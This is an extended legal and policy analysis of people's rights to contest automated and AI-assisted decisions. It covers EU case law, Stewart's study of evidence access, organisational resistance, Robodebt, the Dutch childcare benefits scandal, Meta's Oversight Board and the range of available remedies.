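Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to any regulation of the systems themselves. They distinguish between designing this right as a rule and as a standard. A contestation *rule* sets out the process in advance, including how to complain and how soon the organisation must reply. A contestation *standard* establishes only that people may contest a decision, and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. Either can be *procedural*, guaranteeing only a process,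 or *substantive*, also giving the grounds on which a challenge can succeed.

The table shows how the benefits office might word each design, with the existing law that comes closest.

| Design | At the benefits office | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural standard | "Claimants may contest a decision that the system helped to make" | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions |
| Procedural rule | The office must acknowledge a challenge within 5 days and answer it within 30 | The US procedure for removing and restoring online material after a copyright complaint |
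| Substantive standard | Claimants may contest a cut that rests on irrelevant information | The EU's "right to be forgotten" by search engines |
| Substantive rule | The 30-day procedure applies, and the office must reverse a cut if the year's income was within the limit | The US Fair Credit Billing Act |

The Fair Credit Billing Act shows that a law can specify in detail how a company must handle a complaint. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company about a billing error. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days. Within two billing cycles it must either correct the bill or investigate and explain in writing why the bill is right. A company that skips these steps can lose the right to collect up to $50 of the disputed sum, even if the customer was wrong.

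Unfair risk scores are harder to define in advance than billing errors. A standard can cover systems that nobody had thought of when the law was written, but somebody has to go to court to find out what it requires. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions without saying who must review them or how thoroughly, so an office that offered a five-minute telephone call could claim to have complied until a regulator or judge disagreed. Under a procedural rule, an organisation might meet a thirty-day deadline by sending a form letter. The claimant would therefore do best with a fixed timetable and stated grounds, even if the grounds have to be fairly general.

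Legislators could take some of this from existing procedures for challenging human decisions. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to an Australian government paper that made contestability a principle of AI ethics. The respondents disagreed about what contestability meant, but generally thought it required the same processes as challenging a human decision.

### What EU judges expect of data-protection authorities

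Under the GDPR, a data-protection authority must handle complaints, investigate them "to the extent appropriate" and tell complainants the outcome. The authority in the German state of Hesse took this to mean little more than a right of petition, under which officials must receive and answer a request but courts do not review whether the answer was correct.

Two people who had gone through insolvency tested that view. After six months, the public register deleted the record that a court had released them from their remaining debts, but SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, kept the information for three years. They complained to the authority in Hesse, which refused to act against the agency. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority must examine a GDPR complaint with due diligence, rather than treat it like a petition, and that a court can review the authority's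 decision in full, including whether it was right. The judges also held that the agency could not keep the information for longer than the public register did.

In Case C-768/21, decided in September 2024, the court limited what a complainant can demand. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the authority in Hesse to fine the bank. The court held that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or take any other corrective measure. In exceptional cases it may take no measure, for example if the organisation has already ended the breach and made sure it will not happen again. But the authority must act if a measure is necessary to remedy the breach.

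Together, these rulings entitle a complainant to a diligent examination of her complaint and a decision that a judge can overturn, but they do not let her choose the sanction. If an authority found that the benefits office was still using her data unlawfully, it would have trouble justifying a decision not to act.

The AI Act gives complainants weaker rights than the GDPR. Article 85 requires market surveillance authorities to take complaints into account in their supervision and to handle them under their own procedures, but it does not entitle the complainant to a decision. EU judges may eventually interpret the article as requiring more, as they did with the GDPR, but the AI Act lacks the GDPR's right to take the authority to court.

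### Complaints without evidence

Even a diligent official can do little if a claimant writes only that "the system got me wrong". The office holds the income figures used in the score, the threshold, and the records of how it treated similar claims. If the claimant cannot see any of these, the official has to weigh her unsupported assertion against the office's file.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail.

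| Failure | In the claimant's case | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The letter gives no reason for the cut | An explanation |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter blames her irregular income, but she cannot check the figures or their effect | Access to the data, to similar cases or to a test of the system |
| Evidence without a forum | She can show the error, but nobody has to hear her | A route of appeal |
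| A forum without standards | A panel hears her but has no criteria for deciding | Published standards |
| Standards without a remedy | The panel agrees with her, and the cut remains | A duty to correct the decision |

He argues that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other four. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. That one case involved California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits in 2021 and gave way to public anger and pressure from legislators. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference, since people lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

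With evidence, people could check the data, compare their treatment with other people's, or test how the system responded to a change. One of Stewart's cases concerned iTutorGroup, which hired online tutors. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which brought the lawsuit, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Eric Loomis had no such opportunity when a Wisconsin court sentenced him partly on the basis of a risk score. He could not see how the software weighed his answers, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

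Stewart does not claim that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, defendants settle when their documents look bad, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already seems strong. Stewart classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 two weeks later, he reached the same answer on access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that someone else would agree. His tables differ on the number of resolved cases without access, with 11 in one and 13 in another. Either number is very small, and the groups he used to compare explanations contain only four or five such cases each.

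How he selected and classified cases also causes problems. When searching for regulatory actions, he looked for consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, which are mostly successes by his own definition. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if people could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if their claim was general, so his measure of access partly reflects how specific and testable the claim was.

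Six of the failures with access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart says these lawsuits failed despite full scrutiny of the platforms' algorithms because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what users post. But courts generally dismissed these cases before the platforms had to hand over documents, and the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law instead. If these six count as cases without access, the success rates become 101 of 103 with access and 1 of 17 without. This sharpens the contrast, but six of the failures without access would have had nothing to do with a lack of evidence.

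A fairer comparison leaves out government agencies and well-funded organisations, which nearly always had evidence. Among people who sued with a private lawyer or none, 17 of 23 succeeded with access to evidence and 1 of 9 without it. The same selection problems apply, so these figures are not a sound basis for predicting what a new right to evidence would achieve. But winning without evidence is rare among known cases, which is a good reason to doubt any complaints procedure that requires claimants to do so.

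The law can also change which side loses when evidence is missing. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to prove that a contested decision was fair and lawful. Under that rule, if the benefits office had lost the record of how it calculated the claimant's income, it would have to restore her benefit. If she had to prove the decision was unfair or unlawful, the missing record would defeat her complaint.

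### The right to an explanation and the plea of trade secrets

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 clearly covers decisions a caseworker makes with the help of a score. But the article depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and the rules for systems like the claimant's do not start until December 2027, so an office could argue that it owes her no explanation before then.

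Article 86 addresses what Stewart calls opacity. Under it, the claimant would learn that her irregular income had counted against her, but she would not get the figures or a chance to test them.

The Court of Justice went a little further under the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that the credit firm must explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that the firm might tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

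The benefits claimant, for example, might learn that the same annual income in twelve equal payments would have scored 40 instead of 86. She could use that in an appeal. But the organisation would choose which change to report, and it might choose one that made the system look sensible.

Stewart would let affected people choose which changes to test. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system, and could then try up to 50 variations. In his invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 for a job that requires 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. He acknowledges that companies could make the copy behave better than the real system, and suggests that regulators run unannounced tests. He would not give claimants direct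 access to fraud-detection systems, because fraudsters could learn how to evade them. In those cases, a licensed representative would have to run the tests for the claimant.

Companies often respond to requests for evidence by claiming trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that a firm making this claim must show the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against those of the person asking and decides what she may see. A national law cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. The person still depends on the authority or court to understand the material.

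An American judge found a different solution in a case about teachers in Houston. The school district rated them with a private company's model, and as Pi and colleagues recount, the company's secrecy initially kept them from examining it. In 2017 the judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. He reasoned that the company could keep its model secret, but the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The district settled and stopped using them for that purpose. By the same reasoning, the benefits office could buy a secret system but could not use its scores to cut benefits.

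The woman in Austria and the teachers in Houston had to go to court to make this much progress. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that effective transparency about AI decisions will often be possible only through litigation. Having to go to court makes any complaints procedure weaker for someone who has just lost a third of her benefit.

### How organisations push back

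Pi and colleagues found that the organisations in their 43 cases tended to resist the people who challenged them. They group the organisations' responses into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Character.AI, facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech and not a product |
| Denying or playing down harm | A vice-president of a US eating-disorders charity accused a user of fabricating complaints about its chatbot |
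| Restricting challenges | São Paulo argued that facial recognition in its metro was exempt from Brazil's data-protection law |
| Defending the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" after a false face match led to a pregnant woman's arrest |
| Avoiding scrutiny | A company planning a data centre in Missouri had elected representatives sign agreements that kept them from telling residents the details |
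| Making small concessions or delaying | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring its workers and continued the practice in the meantime |

Some of these responses are compatible with uptake. São Paulo gave a legal reason that a court could assess, and the police chief in Detroit may have been partly right, since officers are supposed to check a match before they arrest anyone. The charity clearly failed at uptake because it dismissed the complaint before finding out whether it was true. It acknowledged the problem only after public scrutiny and further evidence.

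Five factors influenced how the disputes ended:

- whether people could trace a tangible harm to an identifiable organisation;
- whether they had allies and publicity;
- what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anybody could enforce a decision;
- how the challengers framed the problem.

Some cases ended within a year because several of these factors favoured the challengers. When Stanford's hospital allocated its first Covid-19 vaccines, its algorithm passed over nearly all of the junior doctors. The doctors could see the harm and knew who was responsible, and the hospital could easily draw up another list. Pi and colleagues conclude that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. Authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books had a court that could enforce their claim, and they won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion.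 In the European campaign against Clearview AI, the harm was well documented and the campaigners had active allies, but the authorities could not collect their fines.

Tracing the harm was the most important factor at the start, while enforcement mattered most after a victory. How people framed a complaint could help them get past a refusal to disclose evidence. The Houston teachers and people in Idaho whose care budgets the state had cut argued that they had been denied a fair process, which they could show without seeing how the model worked.

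Pi and colleagues worked from public sources such as news reports and court documents, and chose cases for variety. A complaint that an organisation successfully ignored is unlikely to appear in such sources. Their study is therefore a good guide to the tactics a complainant may meet, but it cannot show how often each works. With 43 cases and five overlapping factors, it also cannot establish which factor matters most.

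### The cost of answering

Organisations have good reason to worry about the cost of having to examine every complaint. Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 cuts a year and claimants challenge 4 per cent of them. At the National Audit Office's old figure of £455 an appeal, the 4,000 appeals cost £1.82 million. If one in ten of the challenged cuts was wrong, and each wrong cut costs a claimant £600 a year, the appeals restore £240,000 a year. The office would spend more than £7 on appeals for every £1 restored in the first year. A finance director could reasonably ask whether spending that money on benefits would help claimants more.

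The figure of 4 per cent is Stewart's estimate for disputes about American credit reports. He puts the cost of handling each dispute at $5 to $10, but cites no source for either number. Such a low cost suggests that nobody spends long on each one.

Complaints about the same fault do not need separate investigations. If 1,500 of the 4,000 appeals concern irregular incomes, the office can examine that rule once and apply the result to all of them. The calculation also leaves out the harm a wrong cut does to someone who cannot pay her rent. Fewer mistakes would mean fewer appeals to pay for, so the cost of answering them gives the office a reason to fix the scoring system.

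Some complaints are frivolous, and others are tactical, as when a software company complains about a rival to slow it down. The Austrian data-protection authority refused to handle a complaint from a man who had already sent it 77 in about 20 months, saying his use of the procedure was excessive. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that complaints are not excessive merely because there are many of them. A person whose data many companies have misused may have good reason to complain many times. The authority must show that the person intends to abuse the procedure, and it may then charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, giving its reasons.

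The GDPR's phrase "to the extent appropriate" also lets officials spend less time on a weak complaint than on a serious one. They could first check briefly whether the complaint identifies a decision and whether the facts it alleges, if true, would change the result. Staff under pressure may use this check to reject complaints because they are badly written. The office could guard against that by having somebody else re-examine a random sample of the complaints it rejected at this stage.

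Organisations also fear that people will use complaints to learn how to cheat a system. Stewart replies that 50 attempts are too few to work out how a complicated model behaves, and that Americans have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 without widespread gaming. The landlord comparison is weak for fraud detection, which can depend on secrecy in a way that fair housing does not. Stewart concedes this by making an exception for such systems. The fear of cheating justifies limiting what the claimant may see, but it does not justify the office leaving her letter unanswered.

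### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials treated tens of thousands of childcare benefit claimants as fraudsters or made them repay large sums over minor errors. The tax administration, which pays the benefit, used a risk model to help select claims for checking. Pi and colleagues note that the model counted dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. Officials also applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

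In 2014 the tax administration stopped payments to several hundred families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. It did not choose them by their risk scores, so better software would not have protected them. Many objected and sent in documents. Officials told them that evidence was missing without saying what it was, and left many objections undecided long after the legal deadline. The parents had a formal right to object, but the administration did not properly examine their objections.

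The national ombudsman did investigate the complaints and give reasons. In an August 2017 report on 232 of the families, he found that the administration had treated them disproportionately harshly and recommended compensation, but he could not order anyone to pay it. The families received compensation only after a government-appointed committee reached a similar conclusion in November 2019.

Parents also challenged the demands for repayment in court. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had the authority to overturn the demands, but until October 2019 it accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the courts as well as the tax administration, ministers and parliament itself, and the government resigned the following month. According to Pi and colleagues, the dispute lasted eight years.

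Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, reached the ombudsman's conclusion five months before he published his report. In a memo of March 2017, she advised her superiors that the administration had acted wrongly towards the families from 2014 and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

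## What a successful complaint can change

The Dutch childcare families were able to complain to the ombudsman, who examined their complaints, found in their favour and gave his reasons. They still received no remedy for two years.

### Six remedies, from one decision to the whole system

The table ranks remedies by how far they reach and shows which bodies can order each one and which can usually only recommend it.

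| Remedy | Who can order it | Who can usually only recommend it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting one decision | The operator, a tribunal or a court | The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms | An Australian tribunal cancelled one person's welfare debt |
| Compensating one person | A court and some tribunals | Most ombudsmen | A Canadian tribunal awarded about C$812 to the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misled |
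| Reopening similar cases | A government, a legislature, or a court in a group lawsuit | Ombudsmen and public inquiries | Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked 22,427 fraud findings made by software and found no fraud in 93 per cent |
| Changing the system | A regulator or a court | Meta's Oversight Board | A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department made Meta change how it chooses who sees housing advertisements |
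| Withdrawing the system | A regulator or a court | Advisory ethics panels | The Dutch government stopped using SyRI, a welfare-fraud detection system, after a court ruled against it in 2020 |
| Deleting a model or its data | The US Federal Trade Commission, or a European data-protection authority for personal data | Auditors | Everalbum had to delete face-recognition algorithms in 2021 |

A remedy further down the table does not include the ones above it. For example, a regulator's withdrawal of the scoring system does not repay anyone, and the system may keep running after a court compensates the claimant.

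When an oversight body can order some remedies but only recommend others, the ones it can order are often narrow. This is probably because broad remedies cost more and look more like policymaking, which governments and companies prefer to keep for themselves.

Deletion is the newest of these remedies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, alleged that Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, had turned on face recognition for many users without asking and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The commission's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

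The order covered the models because a company that deletes only its training data can still keep what it gained from using the data. If a model built on unlawfully kept photographs is worth $5 million, a company that pays a $1 million fine and deletes the photographs is still $4 million ahead, unless it must delete the model too.

Deletion does little for the people whose data the company used. Everalbum's users received no money under the order, and the commission does not settle individual complaints. Deletion is also hard to check. Everalbum had to confirm it in a sworn statement, but an outsider cannot easily prove that no copy survives.

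The commission combined several remedies in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms derived from them. If it resumes using the technology, it must investigate customers' complaints and answer them in writing. Under an order like that, the benefits office would lose its scoring system and would have to give future claimants a proper reply, but the claimant would still need a tribunal to get her money back.

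### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that winning individual cases may not change the practice that led to them. People won hundreds of times in a tribunal, but the government kept sending the same kind of debt demand.

The fault lay in a method called income averaging. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. Her employer told the tax office that she had earned A$13,000. The system divided this by 26 and treated her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight. In the 13 fortnights without work, she had truthfully declared no income and received her full benefit, but the system assumed she had been overpaid and could demand some of the money back. Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not show that she had been overpaid.

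Robodebt began with trials in 2015 and went into full operation in September 2016. According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers had previously checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The new system sent 20,000 notifications a week, and recipients had to prove the figures wrong, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. If recipients did not answer, the system averaged their income, raised a debt and added a 10 per cent penalty.

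The department's lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme started, pointing out that the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told ministers in a minute that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later stated that no new legislation was needed.

### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop it

People who received a debt notice could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for income averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances, according to a speech by Emilios Kyrou, a judge who later became the tribunal's president (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

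One of the 431 came from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. In March 2017 he put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and the written arguments it sent did not answer two of his questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful and cancelled the decision.

Carney's ruling fully met the test for authority over the debt in front of him, because the department had to obey it whether it agreed or not, and did. But he could not forbid the department to average other people's incomes, and it went on doing so. Even if each of the 431 decisions had wiped out a whole debt, that would have been one debt for every 884 people the government later refunded.

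The procedure kept these rulings from affecting other cases. The tribunal heard the cases in private at its first level and did not publish the results, so the next person to appeal could not find out that others had won on the same argument. One member's decision did not bind the others. A minority of members accepted averaging, and the department treated their decisions as permission to continue using it.

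The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where decisions usually became public, but it never did so in these cases. Accepting every defeat protected its averaging method. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. Kyrou also records that, in later cases, the department failed in its duty to tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling.

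The law required the head of the Department of Social Services to take relevant tribunal decisions into account, which should have connected the individual cases to the policy, but nobody told the head about those decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read Carney's ruling because nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had 400 people, so they could have read them all at about 33 decisions each, but nobody had the job of noticing that hundreds of the decisions made the same point.

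Other bodies that could look at the whole scheme did no better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017 and had doubts about its legality. The department gave him a recent legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, it gave him a false explanation of why that advice no longer mattered. His report, which departmental staff helped to shape, did not address legality and described the debts as accurate on the available information. Ministers then cited the report against critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version.

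### What ended it

Greggery (2023), one of the barristers who assisted the inquiry, observes in *Justice for Robodebt* that practically everything else had failed before two people went to the Federal Court in 2019. Legal-aid lawyers in Victoria represented them.

The government tried to end the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, as it had ended the tribunal cases. It recalculated her debt from other evidence and arrived at zero. But its lawyers had told it in March 2019 that averaging her income could not establish the debt, and had suggested asking the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser on such questions. In September he confirmed that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount.

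That advice led the government to settle the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, this time with a public declaration by the court that averaged figures could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on averaging alone. A group of recipients began a class action the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of that case. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and it cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

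No judge ordered the government to abandon Robodebt. The court declared the law in a case that both sides had agreed to settle, and ministers chose to end the scheme. But a defeat in the Federal Court would have been public and would have applied to every similar debt, so the government had to find out whether it was going to lose. Once it knew, the class action exposed it to the cost of all the debts together, whereas the 431 tribunal decisions had cost it at most 431 debts.

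Refunds only returned people's own money. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the class action was first settled in 2021 and paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The applicants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the inquiry had uncovered evidence that nobody had considered when they agreed to it. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, with another A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average is about A$3,800 each.

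Even this remedy reached only those who registered for it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, and anyone who missed it gets no compensation. For the 2020 refunds, by contrast, the government used its own records to decide whose debts to repay.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A complaint body can be designed to have strong power over single cases and weak power over policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions about what users may post. Meta has promised to restore or remove a post when the Board rules that it should, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and software. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations.

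The Board used both powers in a case about a video of a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. In June 2023 it ruled that Meta had to remove the video and recommended that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The Board had more influence on software in a case that Meta tried to close early. Instagram's automatic filter had removed a Brazilian user's pictures of breast cancer symptoms as nudity. Meta restored the post and argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board heard the case anyway in January 2021 and recommended that Meta improve the filter and tell people when a machine had removed their posts. Meta later taught the filter to recognise text about breast cancer. According to the Board, in one month of 2023 the change sent human reviewers about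 2,500 posts that the software would previously have deleted.

By the end of 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and counted about three-quarters as carried out or in progress. That is a respectable figure for an advisory body, but it gives a recommendation to publish a clearer rule the same weight as one to rebuild a filter. A board that wants a good record therefore has the same reason to ask for little as the ombudsman with 98 successes. The Board's influence also depends on Meta wanting its advice. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the Board complained afterwards that the company had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure.

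The Board's binding power covers very few people. In 2023 users sent it almost 400,000 appeals, and it issued just over 50 decisions, fewer than one for every 7,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90 per cent of those cases, but it chooses difficult and important ones, so this rate doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall. Meta has agreed to consider applying each ruling to identical posts in a similar context where Meta judges this technically feasible, which extends the reach of a decision somewhat.

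### The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can go to an independent dispute body, certified by a national regulator, if a platform removes their post or rejects their report about someone else's. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body cannot impose its decision on either side.

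According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. The figure counts the bodies' decisions, whether or not the platform acted on them. If a user wins but her post stays down, she has received only an opinion that she was right.

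A weak decision is easier to defend if a stronger one is available afterwards. *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2024) explains that EU law guarantees a court as the last resort, so a member state may require people to try an administrative body first. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such a rule from Slovakia in 2017 because it spared the courts unnecessary work. But the procedures must not make it "virtually impossible or excessively difficult" to exercise a right. People who use the platform dispute bodies can still sue, but few will hire a lawyer over a deleted post.

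De Gregorio and Demková worry more about the number of complaint routes than about the weakness of any one route. The same automated decision may fall under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, each with its own complaints procedure and authority. They argue that adding procedures can leave people less sure where to complain, unless the authorities work together.

### Contact points and development banks

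Bodies that can investigate complaints but cannot order a remedy have a much longer record outside technology. Governments that adopt the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints about breaches and offers to mediate. The office cannot make a company take part in mediation or pay compensation.

OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that helps people bring such complaints, examined 250 of them in *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015). About 14 per cent had led to some beneficial result, and only three (about 1 per cent) had directly improved conditions for the people harmed. The OECD reports much better results for the complaints that contact points accepted for examination between 2011 and 2015. About half ended in an agreement, and about 36 per cent led the company to change a policy.

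The two counts are compatible. The OECD left out complaints that the contact points had rejected at the start, and it counted agreements and new policies, which are not yet remedies. OECD Watch counted complaints from communities and campaigners and applied a stricter standard to the results. Some complaints do lead to a remedy. In 2017, after mediation by the Dutch contact point, Heineken compensated 168 former workers of its Congolese subsidiary, though Heineken was a well-known company and had agreed to negotiate.

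Development banks have similar bodies for people harmed by the projects they finance. In 2011 fishing communities in Gujarat complained about a coal-fired power station that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had helped to fund. The corporation's complaints office found in 2013 that the corporation had not properly considered the project's effects on them. Management disputed much of this, and the office could not overrule management. The communities then sued in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the corporation did not have absolute immunity, but lower courts later dismissed the case on other grounds.

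The share of successful complaints is harder to give for the banks, because their complaint offices record agreements and findings more consistently than what people eventually received, and a finding against the bank may bring no remedy, as in Gujarat.

### The criteria in Principle 31

The United Nations has a standard for judging such bodies. Principle 31 of its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, says a complaints mechanism outside the courts should be:

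- *legitimate*, so that the people it serves trust it and it answers for the fairness of its procedure;
- *accessible*, which includes help for people who face barriers;
- *predictable*, with known stages, a rough timetable and clear possible outcomes;
- *equitable*, giving complainants the information and advice they need to take part on fair terms;
- *transparent* with the parties about progress, and with the public about its performance;
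- *rights-compatible*, in that its outcomes respect human rights;
- *a source of continuous learning*, using complaints to prevent future ones.

A mechanism that a company runs itself should also be based on dialogue with the people it is meant for.

Nearly all of these criteria concern the procedure. A contact point could be trusted, well known, punctual and open, and still close a case with nothing for the complainant because the company withdrew. Only "rights-compatible" has much to do with the result, and none of the criteria requires that anyone be able to enforce it.

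The poor record of the contact points does not refute Principle 31, because many of them fell short of its criteria. Some were hard to find, slow, or close to the ministries that promote trade. The record also gives the principle little support. Stronger support would require evidence that mechanisms which met more of the criteria produced more remedies, separate from the effect of binding powers. If a mechanism counts as rights-compatible only when it produces remedies, that criterion describes success and does not help to explain it.

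The list is more useful for diagnosing a particular failure. Robodebt's tribunal was independent and often applied the law correctly. It failed on transparency, because its rulings were secret, and above all on learning, because 431 complaints about one fault did not get the fault fixed.

### Settling with the people who complain

Critics argue that individual remedies can even help a bad system survive, because an operator can buy off the few people who complain and treat the payments as a running cost.

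On the earlier figures, the benefits office could afford to settle every appeal. It makes 10,000 wrong cuts worth £600 each, and 100 people appeal. If it paid each of them £50,000 to withdraw, it would spend £5 million and still be more than £900,000 better off than if it had made no wrong cuts. In practice it would need to offer only the £600. A claimant who owes rent cannot be expected to refuse the money so that a tribunal can rule on the scoring system for other people's benefit.

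Quietly correcting a decision helps the complainant but removes the best opportunity for somebody to examine the cause. The government handled Masterton's debt this way, and Meta tried to close the breast cancer case in the same way.

This is a serious weakness, but individual remedies are still worth having. A successful claimant gets her money back, and Amato's case began as an individual complaint. Refusing to let people settle would make them carry the burden of reforming the system. It is better to let the claimant settle and require someone else to follow up the fault she exposed.

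### When repeated complaints trigger a review

In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agencies set up systems to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. A royal commission can only make recommendations, but the Australian Government's *Government response* accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

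A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems that show up in its cases, and must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. The president can also send a case that raises a wider issue to a senior panel and make the agency attend. Other tribunal members, unless they are judges, must then take the panel's decision into account in similar cases. A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate the problem and report to parliament.

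Kyrou believed that under these rules the tribunal would have confronted Robodebt by March 2017. As head of the tribunal, he had an interest in saying so, but he also pointed out that the department could still have settled the case before the panel ruled. He said the president could respond by warning ministers and referring the issue to the council at the same time, so that settling with one applicant would no longer keep it hidden. That would have brought the issue into the open, but it might not have changed the minds of ministers who had already defended the scheme against much public criticism.

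*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, proposes that cities link complaints more directly to a power to stop the system. The thesis is about software that assesses public space, such as a model that rates from photographs how welcoming a street is. Residents would have four levels of challenge, which the right-hand column applies to the benefits office.

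| Level | What a resident can ask for | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correction | A correction to inaccurate information about the system | The city's website says that the system ignores irregular income |
| Challenge to an output | A review of one result and the data behind it | The claimant disputes her score of 86 |
| Challenge to a use | A pause while somebody checks whether the use goes beyond what the city approved | The office starts using the scores to decide whose home to inspect |
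| Challenge to the system | An audit, or a review of whether to reauthorise or retire the system, where harm is systematic | Shift workers show that the system penalises them as a group |

Groups as well as individuals can use the highest level. A cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm is itself a reason to pause the system or reconsider its authorisation. It can also prompt an extra meeting of a standing panel of 12 to 18 people, most of them residents chosen to reflect the city's population. The panel only makes recommendations, and a committee of the elected council approves high-impact systems and major changes in their use. An independent office hears appeals and can commission audits.

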